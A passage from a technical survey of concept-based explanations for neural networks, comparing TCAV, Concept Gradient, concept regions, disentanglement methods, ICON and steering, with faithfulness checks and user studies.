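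The linear assumption may not explain the whole gap. The sensitivities measure the change in the target per unit of distance in the activations, but the true weights measure it per unit of the concept, so even a perfect CAV could give the wrong number. Converting the sensitivities to the same units would have made the comparison fairer.

### Naming a bird's attributes

Bai and colleagues' larger test again used the 112 bird attributes. It measured recall at 30, the share of a bird's labelled attributes that ranked among the 30 most important for its photograph. A random ranking would give a recall of about 27%.

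| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73% | 98% |
| ResNet50 | 61% | 98% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 98% |

These are each method's best results. The paper's introduction puts the lead over CAVs at only 6%, which doesn't fit its own table.

A method gets high recall by naming attributes that the bird has, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network recognises one species entirely by its bill. A correct explanation would put the bill first and could list the other attributes in any order, so its recall would be poor. Ranking the attributes by the detectors' scores would probably give excellent recall, since the detectors are about 97% accurate. But that ranking would not depend on the species classifier, so it could not explain the classifier's prediction.

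The labels make this problem worse because Bai and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A photograph can therefore be labelled with a belly colour even when the belly is hidden. High recall shows that Concept Gradient links species to their typical attributes much better than CAVs do. That is a reasonable sanity check, but it doesn't show which attributes the classifier relies on.

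The same problem affects two other comparisons. A sum without double counting requires calculating all the weights together, but doing so reduced recall on Inception v3 from 98% to 31%. Bai and colleagues conclude that separate weights match people's judgements better. The joint weights might still describe the network more accurately, because they don't credit several related attributes for the same effect. Dividing by the length and dividing by the squared length gave the same recall, so the extreme scaling in their small example is probably rare in trained networks.

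### Regions instead of directions

In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed a different way to avoid the linear assumption. Their example is a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the activations for the four animals lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but it can't separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. They therefore train a classifier with a curved boundary, which can mark out separate regions for tigers and zebras.

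A region has no single direction, so they can't calculate a sensitivity. Their replacement for the TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They compared both scores with the share of images in each class that people had labelled with the concept:

| Data | Correlation for regions | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
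| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Regions seem to be better detectors, but the new score doesn't involve the class score, so it would stay the same even if the later layers did not use the concept. The correlations again measure how well a method finds concepts that are present, which TCAV was never meant to measure. A crow has no yellow wings, but its class score could still rise if the activations moved in the direction for yellow wings.

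Curved boundaries aren't always necessary either. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and tested whether its activations contained the grades that doctors use. Detectors with linear boundaries were 90–100% accurate.

### Directions less affected by noise

A linear classifier can separate the examples well and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose that stripes raise the first activation but don't change the second, while changes in lighting raise or lower both together. To cancel out the lighting, the best classifier subtracts some of the second activation from the first, so its CAV might point along (1, −0.8). If the target score falls as the second activation rises and doesn't depend on the first, the CAV will give a positive sensitivity to stripes, even though stripes have no effect on the score.

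Pahde and colleagues (2025) avoid this by predicting the activations from the concept labels instead of the labels from the activations. For yes-or-no labels, the resulting direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, lighting that varies equally in both sets averages out, leaving a direction close to (1, 0). In a similar two-dimensional test, the sensitivity computed with the classifier's CAV depended on the direction of the noise, while the difference of averages correctly gave zero.

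They also trained networks on synthetic birds in which only one part, such as the wing or the beak, identified each species. A network had to use that part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three network designs with the difference of averages, but only in ResNet18 with classifiers. However, this measure ignores whether the TCAV score is above or below 0.5, so a part that wrongly appeared to lower the network's score for the species in every image would also get a perfect result.

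Recent work increasingly uses the difference of averages. Elisha and colleagues chose it in 2026 because it is less sensitive to small disturbances. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable CAVs and cite a measurement that it is about 46 times faster to compute. But Pahde and colleagues advise keeping the classifier to decide whether a concept is present, since it separates the examples better. To calculate a concept's contribution, it may be best to take its score from a classifier and calculate its weight along the difference of averages.

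### Which method to use

The choice depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does a concept tend to raise or lower a class's score? | TCAV, using the difference of averages and a test against random vectors |
| How much does each concept add to one image's score, and how much is unexplained? | An additive explanation |
| How much does one concept add to one image's prediction, without a full list? | Schrouff and colleagues' integrated amounts |
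| How fast does the score change with a concept that a linear classifier detects poorly? | Concept Gradient |
| Do the activations contain the concept at all? | A trained classifier, with a curved boundary if a linear one fails |

TCAV and additive explanations also work well together. If an explanation of "young" leaves a large residual, TCAV is a quick way to test candidate concepts that have no labels in CelebA, such as wrinkles. A TCAV score reliably close to 0 would mean that moving the activations towards "wrinkled" consistently lowers the "young" score. It would then be worth labelling enough photographs to train a good wrinkle detector and adding the detector to the sum. If the residual barely shrinks, wrinkles explain little that the other concepts don't already cover, even if their effect on the "young" score is consistently negative.

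## Separating concepts that occur together

Beards and moustaches often appear in the same photographs, so a detector for one tends to respond to the other as well. If a network's "male" score depended only on beards, an explanation could still attribute much of the score to moustaches. This is the main way explanations through concepts go wrong, and it is hard to notice because the contributions can still add up to the score. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with birds. A classifier may recognise cardinals by their crest, but the "red plumage" concept is also active on every picture of a cardinal, so it looks like the reason for the prediction.

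A small invented example shows how the credit moves. A beard raises a layer's first activation by 1, a moustache raises the second by 1, and the "male" score is simply the first activation. Half the faces have a beard, half have a moustache, and 90% of the faces with one also have the other. The average activations with a moustache minus those without are then (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1), because 90% of faces with a moustache have a beard, compared with 10% of the rest. The direction for "beard" is (1, 0.8) for the same reason. Detectors that use these directions get the following weights for "male":

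| | Beard | Moustache |
|---|---|---|
| What the network uses | 1 | 0 |
| Weights calculated one at a time | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Weights calculated jointly | 2.78 | −2.22 |

If we calculate each concept's weight separately, the moustache gets 80% as much weight as the beard. The joint weights give the right total for every face, but they make a moustache look like evidence against "male".

A trained classifier would do better here because the second activation alone identifies a moustache perfectly. But if that activation were noisy, the classifier would also use the beard as a clue, so its direction would lean toward the beard too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out that the TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other.

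### Scoring concepts singly or jointly

Even with perfectly accurate detectors, the two ways of calculating weights can disagree completely. In 2022 Bai and colleagues gave an example with a target $t = x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Calculated singly, the weight of $c_0$ is 1 and the weight of $c_1$ is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1}{1^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{1.1}{1.01} \approx 1.09.$$

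(Their appendix prints 1.01, which is only the denominator.) The joint weights have to rebuild the target exactly, and only one pair does so:

$$t = -9c_0 + 10c_1.$$

The weight of −9 is correct if $c_1$ stays fixed. Raising $c_0$ by 1 means raising $x_0$ by 1, and $x_1$ must fall by 10 to keep $c_1$ where it was, so the target falls by 9. The single weight instead includes the effect of $c_1$ rising along with $c_0$. Someone who wants to know what usually happens to the score when a concept becomes stronger may prefer the single weight. But with both features at 1, the single contributions again add up to more than the target, about 2.2 instead of 2.

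Joint weights are also fragile. If the detector for $c_1$ used a coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the joint weights would change to −19 and 20, while the single weight of $c_1$ would only fall from 1.09 to 1.05. For two concepts whose gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the joint weight of the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{s_1 - \rho s_2}{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the single weights. As the gradients approach the same direction, the denominator approaches zero. In Bai and colleagues' example the cosine is 0.995, so the formula magnifies small errors about a hundredfold. Allowing only positive weights, as Zhou and colleagues do, prevents such extremes, but here it would give $c_1$ a weight of 1.09 and $c_0$ nothing at all.

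Recall on bird attributes drops from 0.98 with single weights to 0.31 with joint ones, but this doesn't show which weights are right. The joint weights could be correct and still lower recall, because an attribute with a weight of −9 falls to the bottom of the ranking even if the bird has it and the classifier relies on it. But a joint calculation over 112 overlapping attributes may also produce mostly magnified noise, which would lower recall just as much. To find out, someone would have to change one attribute at a time and compare the change in the class score with both sets of weights.

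### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to separate the concepts' directions before anyone calculates a weight. Their diagnostic is a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of CAVs. For CelebA's 40 attributes, the table has two large blocks, one of attributes associated with women and one of attributes associated with men. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also have very similar directions. They summarise each concept's row of the table as its orthogonality,

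$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(c_i, c_j)|,$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts. A value of 1 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others. The average can hide a serious overlap, though. If "beard" and "moustache" had identical directions but were perpendicular to the other 38 attributes, both would still score 0.97, so the table itself is the better diagnostic.

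To pull the directions apart, Erogullari and colleagues train all the CAVs together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term keeps each direction close to the difference of averages. The second term is a penalty that is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so $CC^\top$ contains their cosine similarities if each CAV has length 1. The setting $\beta$ increases the penalty for chosen pairs.

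They tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18, two older image networks, which they trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Within 300 passes through the data, the directions became almost or completely perpendicular. They checked the detectors with AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting level. The effect varied by concept. "Pale skin" improved the most, "black hair" hardly changed, and "young" lost the most. Grey hair is a useful clue to age, so a direction for "young" that has to be perpendicular to "grey hair" probably loses some of that information. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but very large values made the AUROC drop sharply.

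The new directions also changed images more selectively. Erogullari and colleagues added each version of the "necktie" direction to the activations of a network that generates faces. The original direction added a moustache and glasses as well as a necktie, while the new, perpendicular direction added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face. They show this only on example images.

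In a quantitative test, they stamped text on 40% of the blond training photographs and 0.5% of the others, and often added a white box to the photographs with text. The classifier learned to treat the text as a sign of blond hair. Subtracting the original "timestamp" direction from the activations slightly improved accuracy on photographs with text but considerably reduced it on clean ones. Subtracting the perpendicular direction instead gave good accuracy on both.

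However, the true directions for two concepts may not be perpendicular. In the beard example, the penalty would recover the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because they happen to be perpendicular. If a moustache instead moved the activations along (0.6, 0.8), the true directions would be 53 degrees apart, and no perpendicular pair could match both. CelebA also has labels for "no beard" and "goatee", whose directions should be roughly opposite. It therefore seems wiser to use the penalty only on pairs that there is an independent reason to separate.

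### Dividing the variance between concepts

In August 2026, Rane and colleagues proposed ICON, which leaves the directions alone and calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept accounts for, given all the others. The list of concepts includes the outcome, which is the correct answer that the network was trained to predict. The method has two steps:

1. Find the weighted mixture of concepts and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract what they explain and repeat, until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
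2. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights and use them in that order to predict the mixture of activations. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts ranked above it have not explained.

Adding up the credit over all pairs gives each concept a share of the layer's variance. These shares and the unexplained share sum to 1.

The second step credits the variance that two concepts both explain to the higher-ranked one. Suppose that "beard" alone explains 60% of a mixture's variance, "moustache" alone explains 40%, and both together explain 62%. If "beard" ranks higher, it gets 60% and "moustache" gets 2%. In the opposite order, "moustache" gets 40% and "beard" gets 22%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine the right division, and they chose this rule because it reduces false alarms. However, a concept the network uses can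 get almost no credit if it overlaps with a stronger one.

The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could change one property at a time and record how much the activations varied. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, and many of the others merely correlated with those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. The error ranges from 0, when a method divides the credit perfectly, to 1, for complete disagreement.

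| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. ICON also needed only about 250 images for a stable result. But for the output score, which is what an additive explanation explains, a simple regression measure did just as well. It measures how much worse the fit becomes when one concept is removed from the regression. The comparison with probes and CAVs also favours ICON somewhat, because the reference is a share of variance, which probes and CAVs aren't designed to measure.

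The skin-cancer experiments reproduce the beard problem in a real classifier. Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a VGG-16 on each version. The lens's importance for the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the variance that the concepts and diagnoses explained. They then took a network trained with the lens and measured the importance of a timestamp that was absent from its training images. In the test images, they made the timestamp coincide with the lens more and more often, up to a correlation of 0.95. ICON assigned the timestamp less than 1% throughout. CAVs from the difference of averages assigned it about 9%, more than an even split among the 18 concepts and diagnoses, and CAVs from classifiers ranged from 0.5% to 11%. The difference of averages handles random noise well but does not reliably separate concepts that occur together.

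ICON also exposed a shortcut in a network that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans. The network was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the network's output to sex than to any other concept, and almost nothing further to binge drinking. When the network was retrained on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy was only 53.3%, so it lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Although the retrained network is a different one, the drop suggests that most of the useful signal came from sex.

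ICON found no important shortcut in a second network, which estimated people's age from brain scans. It attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. Probes ranked employment status and sex highly, but both are related to age. Rane and colleagues built test groups in which a concept no longer correlated with age. They could do this for six of the eight concepts that ICON or the probes had ranked highest, including sex. The network's average error never changed by more than 0.07 years. A more sensitive statistical test found small dependencies on three concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

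ICON is limited in explaining single predictions because it describes a whole set of images, its shares have no sign, and it detects only linear relationships. It can identify which concepts to include in an additive explanation, but it can't replace the explanation.

### When steering one concept moves several

Concepts can look separate in the activations and still affect the output together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied this using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, with sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M (2023) and Gemma-2-2B (2024). Most of the features the autoencoders learned were informative about only one of the four concepts, though each concept was usually spread over many features.

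They then steered the models by changing the activations to strengthen a concept. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the entry that correlated with it most and set that entry to five times its highest normal activation. A classifier on the final layer measured how much every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Since the sum covers seven to nine other values, a score of 0.25 means the intended effect was only about twice the average side effect.

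Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the autoencoder's training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9, and selectivity did not consistently get worse. This suggests that the side effects did not arise simply because the concepts occurred together in those sentences. However, the language models had learned from ordinary text, so their later layers may already have linked concepts that the new sentences kept apart. Correlation can also affect the dictionary itself. In simulations for *Feature Hedging* (2025), an autoencoder with too few entries mixed two correlated features when the sparsity penalty was low, while one with enough entries separated them.

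Steering two entries at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. This does not prove that the entries are independent, because each can still change several concepts. But it makes side effects predictable, so steering a second entry in the opposite direction could in principle cancel them.

Five times the normal maximum is a strong intervention, and later work suggests that an intervention's strength affects its side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that side effects on newer tests of Gemma-2 models generally grew as steering became more effective. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect that steering one concept had on another correlated with the distance between them in a map of the model's beliefs, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for themes. Researchers could use such a map to predict likely side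 effects, but they would miss many of them.

Mueller and colleagues suggest training directly for independent effects. Rountree and colleagues do something similar by keeping most of a network fixed and training a new final part that computes its output only from named concepts. Extra losses train this part so that absent concepts have no effect, present concepts are enough to produce the correct output, and the separate effects add up. The resulting explanations apply to the new final part, not the original one. The method also doesn't fully solve the cardinal problem, because if crests and red plumage always occur together in the training images, the "red plumage" detector can respond to crests and still match every label.

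### What to do in practice

A sensible first step is to compare a table of how often the concepts' labels occur together with a table of the cosine similarities between their directions. If both show an overlap, the example images may be the cause, and better examples may fix it. If the directions are similar but the labels rarely occur together, the network may use the same features for both concepts, and more images are unlikely to help.

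Concepts that can't yet be separated should appear in the explanation as a group, such as "facial hair", with a single contribution calculated jointly. The group's total is much more stable than the contributions of its individual concepts. In Bai and colleagues' example, when both features are 1, their jointly calculated contributions are −9 and 11. If the coefficient of 0.1 changes to 0.2, the contributions become −4 and 6, but the total is still 2.

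The next step is to collect examples that break the correlation, such as faces with a moustache but no beard and faces with a beard but no moustache. Mueller and colleagues note that a few such examples can be enough in theory, but that without further assumptions no method can separate two concepts that always occur together. In practice, it is better to collect enough examples to balance the set, so that beards are equally common with and without a moustache. In the invented example, the difference of averages would then give exactly (0, 1) for "moustache". But some combinations may not exist. Rane and colleagues could not separate employment status from age because their youngest groups contained no retired people.

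When concepts occur together, only an intervention can show which one the network uses. One could edit the moustache out of a photograph, leave the beard, and record the change in the "male" score, then do the reverse. The scores of the other concepts need checking too. If removing the moustache also lowers the "beard" score, the edit or the detector has not separated the two. When the intervention changes activations instead of the photograph, it is safer to start with a small change and increase it gradually, noting when the scores of other concepts begin to change.

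## Checking that an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can name sensible concepts whose contributions add up to the target score and still be wrong about the network. Six checks help detect such errors, and they are best run in this order because the later ones mean little if the concept detectors are poor.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test each detector on held-out data | The detector matches the labels | Whether the labels are right, and whether the network uses the concept |
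| Compare the rebuilt score with the original | Little of the score is missing | Whether the right concepts got the credit |
| Remove the top-ranked concepts | The prediction depends on something in them | Whether the removal disturbed anything else |
| Keep only the top-ranked concepts | They carry enough information for the prediction | Whether the network could manage without them |
| Repeat with random concepts | The ranking beats chance | Whether the concepts have the right names |
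| Repeat with another dataset or seed | The result is not an accident of one run | Whether every run has the same flaw |

### Detectors and their labels

A detector's measured accuracy on held-out data is only as reliable as the labels, which now often come from another model. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, labelled their images with OWLv2, a program that searches a picture for what a phrase describes. They tested it on 236 pairs of phrases, each with a true description and a false one about the same objects, such as a dog jumping for a frisbee and a dog resting beside it. OWLv2 ranked the true phrase higher 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and accepted 97% of the false phrases.

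OWLv2's ordinary labels were better. In an audit of 151 images, people agreed with 90.7% of the concepts it had marked as present. But OWLv2 had searched each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, and training treated all other concepts as absent. In the audit's sample of unlisted concepts that the model scored highly, 72.9% were in the image. Many of a detector's apparent false positives may therefore be concepts that are present but missing from the labels.

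A detector should also respond to the right part of the image. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four datasets. They blacked out 50 different combinations of regions in each photograph and recorded how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence they covered and how much the concept's score changed. They compared a segmentation model, which outlines each structure, with a vision-language model, which answers questions about the image. The ranges below cover the four datasets.

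| Concept | Segmentation model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.18–0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.17–0.38 |

Neither model was better for every concept, so an average over concepts would hide the weak detectors. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used ten photographs per dataset. Since the test involves no diagnosis, it can show that a vessel score depends on visible vessels, but not that a diagnosis depends on the vessel score.

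### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Matching the original score is a weak test of whether the right concepts got the credit. Removing concepts and keeping only certain concepts are stronger tests, because they compare the ranking with the network's behaviour. Let $K$ be the $k$ concepts with the largest contributions, $\hat{y}$ the original target score, $\hat{y}_{-K}$ the score after removing those concepts, and $\hat{y}_{K}$ the score after removing everything else. Then

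$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-K}, \qquad \text{sufficiency gap} = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{K}.$$

A good explanation should have large comprehensiveness, because removing the main reasons should lower the network's score, and a small sufficiency gap, because those reasons should nearly be enough to produce the score by themselves. The network has to recalculate its score for both measures, because subtracting terms from the explainer's own sum, as in the removal test on CLIP's explanations, tests only that sum.

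Suppose a network computes its "bird" score as a weighted sum of three concept scores, with a weight of 4 for "head" and 1 each for "wing" and "legs". If all three concepts score 1 on a photograph, the "bird" score is 6. An explainer that gives "wing" a weight of 4 and the other two a weight of 1 also produces a total of 6.

| Concept | Contribution according to the explainer | Drop when removed | Score when kept alone |
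|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Legs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explainer matches the score perfectly, but removing its top concept lowers the score by only 1, compared with an average of 2 for a random concept. The sufficiency gap is 5, compared with an average of 4 for a random concept. A correct explanation would rank "head" first and have a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency gap of 2.

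The two measures can disagree even when an explanation is correct. If a network's "dog" score is the larger of its eye score and its nose score, and both are 5, removing the eyes changes nothing, yet the eyes alone preserve the whole score. If the "dog" score is instead the smaller of the two, removing the eyes reduces it to zero, and so does keeping only the eyes. Reporting both measures is therefore worthwhile.

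### Keeping and removing concepts in practice

Shi and colleagues ran both tests on a classifier built on CLIP. The classifier turns the image and each class name into concept scores, multiplies the matching scores, and adds up only the five largest products. They report accuracy after each change, where higher is better when concepts are kept and lower is better when they are removed. On ImageNet, the unchanged classifier was right 81.7% of the time.

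| Number of concepts | Keep the top ones | Keep random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

On photographs of birds, keeping only the top three concepts gave 72.6% accuracy, close to the original 76.5%, while removing them reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Keeping only three random concepts gave 57.2%, and removing them gave 27.2%.

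Keeping five concepts preserves the accuracy almost automatically because the classifier adds up only five, so the rows for one to three concepts are more informative. The random control is also hard to beat, because it draws only from the concepts with a positive contribution. There are about ten of these per prediction, so five drawn at random would include two or three of the top five on average.

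These results mainly show how few concepts each prediction depends on. They do little to test the ranking, which can hardly be wrong because the contributions are the terms of this classifier's score. The same tests would be a meaningful check on the ranking from an explainer trained separately from the network.

Neither test checks the concept names, so shuffling them would leave every number in the table unchanged. Shi and colleagues therefore tried raising the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. When they shuffled which label belonged to which score, using five random seeds, accuracy was only 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds.

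This supports the names, but the labels may have partly revealed each image's correct class. If the test images were labeled in the same way as the training images, OWLv2 searched each one only for concepts from its correct class. In a separate analysis, deleting all concepts outside the correct class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. A blind test of 60 bird concepts avoids this problem. GPT-4o saw a concept's name and two groups of images, and picked the group that activated the concept more strongly in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The names therefore seem meaningful, though many are probably imprecise.

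### When removal misleads

Removing a concept can put the network in a state that it never reaches on real inputs. Suppose that an activation $a$ for fur is always between 4 and 8 on real photographs, and that the network computes

$$\hat{y} = a - 5\max(0,\ 3 - a).$$

The second term is zero on every real photograph, so training never corrected it. For a photograph with $a = 6$, the target score is 6. Setting $a$ to zero lowers it to −15, a drop of 21, which makes fur look very important. Lowering $a$ to 4, the smallest value on real photographs, reduces the score by only 2.

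Shi and colleagues found that the size of an edit strongly affects accuracy. Raising the labelled concepts by a small amount gave the 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Doubling the amount gave 84.7%, and doubling it again gave 77.3%, which is worse than no edit. Setting every unlabelled concept to zero instead lowered accuracy to 50.7%, even though the labelled concepts kept their original scores. Missing labels probably explain part of that drop, but someone who saw only the drop might conclude that the deleted concepts were all good reasons for the predictions.

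A safer way to remove a concept is to give it a low value that occurs in real data. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) does this for a network that detects manipulated faces. Even then, the change may create a combination of values that no photograph produces, such as a very low "beak" score with a high "feathers" score. It therefore helps to compare several replacement values. If the ranking of concepts changes with the value used, the removal test can't show which concepts matter.

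### Swapping concepts between inputs

Vanian and colleagues also tested their explanation by mixing activations from two faces, without removing anything. They split a layer's activations into a base, where every concept detector is undecided, and 16 concept directions, each with a coefficient. They then combined the base from one face with the coefficients from another and passed the result through the rest of the network. If the coefficients contain what the network uses, its answer for the combination should match its answer for the second face.

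It did so 87.34% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because the network has only two answers, "real" and "fake", and about 78% of the test images are fake. If the pairs were random, both images would have the same correct label in about 66% of them, even before any swap. A more informative test would use only pairs whose two images the network classified differently before the swap.

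In a second experiment, Vanian and colleagues adjusted the coefficients of misclassified faces and got the right answer in 99.8% of cases. This shows that the directions give strong control over the output, but not that they caused the original mistakes, since a large enough change in many other directions might also flip the answer. Vanian and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would test this.

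One of the 16 concepts shows an extreme gap between sensitivity and contribution. Its sensitivity for "real" was 0.98, among the highest, but its detector found it in 0.0% of the images.

### Repeating the analysis

A different set of labelled images can change an explanation completely, as the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal showed. Lists of concepts written by a language model vary too. Shi and colleagues generated a list for the same 100 classes five times. The number of concepts shared by two lists, divided by the number of concepts in either list, averaged 0.48, even though they counted near-synonyms as shared. Two lists of equal length with this overlap have about 65% of their entries in common, so an important concept could easily be on one list and missing from the other.

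A weak explanation can still be repeatable, so agreement between runs is reassuring only if the explanation passes the other checks. When Mollapour and colleagues repeated their analysis on unchanged images, the importance scores had a standard deviation below 0.02 in every case. On one dataset, the optic disc was the vision-language model's most repeatable concept but also had the lowest faithfulness, at 0.22.

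Small, irrelevant changes to the input are a harder test than repetition. Mollapour and colleagues added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With the segmentation model, explanations for the optic disc scored at least 0.96 when a date was added. Explanations for blood vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 when a logo was added.

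### What people find reasonable

An explanation can pass all these checks without helping anyone. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested their decomposition by asking people recruited online to compare it with ordinary heatmaps and with single units labelled by Network Dissection. Raters saw one prediction with two explanations, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and marked on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each comparison had 200 evaluations from at least 40 workers. For all four networks, raters on average found the decomposition more reasonable than the alternatives.

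The raters could not know what the network had used, so they judged whether the concepts suited the scene. The question therefore favors explanations that make a network look sensible. One rater rejected an explanation because it listed features that "are not attributes of a locker room", but the explanation would have been accurate if the network had relied on those features. The decomposition traced VGG16's "crosswalk" label partly to "airplane", and raters would probably find that unreasonable even though it may reveal a real flaw.

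A second experiment came closer to measuring usefulness. Raters compared explanations of the same type for two networks that had made the same prediction. They found ResNet50's explanations more reasonable than those of three shallower networks, and about as reasonable as those of a mirrored copy of ResNet50. Raters told the networks apart better with the decomposition than with one kind of heatmap, and about as well as with another. They could thus learn something about a network's quality from a single image, but not whether that prediction was right.

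### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is a more direct measure of understanding. *ConSim* (2025) describes it as how correctly and efficiently a user can predict a method's results. *ConSim* uses language models in place of human users, which makes testing cheaper but doesn't show whether people would benefit in the same way.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested whether people could guess a text classifier's output after reading an explanation of it. With the study's own method, ECO-Concept, they were right 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for an earlier concept method. Both methods beat having no explanation. However, an explanation can reveal the output it explains. If it lists "pleasant taste" as the main reason, a reader can guess that the review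 is positive without learning how the classifier would treat another review. Asking people to predict the output on new texts, without showing them explanations for those texts, would better test whether they had learned this.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

Two recent studies tested whether people make better decisions with concepts. Both used concept bottleneck models, where a user can change a concept's score and see the answer change. The results may not carry over to an ordinary network with an additive explanation, because changing a concept in the sum doesn't change what the network does.

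*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The models used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

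| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant, and even the best groups were only slightly more accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time. But concepts did help people resist the model's errors on emails. When the model was wrong, people who could see but not edit the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

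About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others mostly edited concepts the model had wrong. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. Excluding the people who never edited raised the group's accuracy in that task to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone. Some of this gain may have come from more motivated people being more likely to edit, but the same exclusion made no difference in the email task, so Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains all of it. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see, as with the birds.

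Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar pattern in smaller groups. In a card game with 104 players, showing concepts increased both agreement with the model and the share of correct moves. Players using the more accurate model chose the right move 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without them. Editing concepts increased agreement further but didn't significantly improve the moves, and Furby and colleagues warn that it sometimes led to too much trust.

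Twelve people with expertise in dermatology also used a model to tell melanoma from a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. The experts agreed with it 82% of the time on images where they edited no concepts, but agreed with its first answer 66% of the time on images where they did. The experts who edited concepts were right about as often as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Their edits often made the concept scores more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate. One likely reason is that the model did not weigh the concepts as a dermatologist would. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

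### A report template

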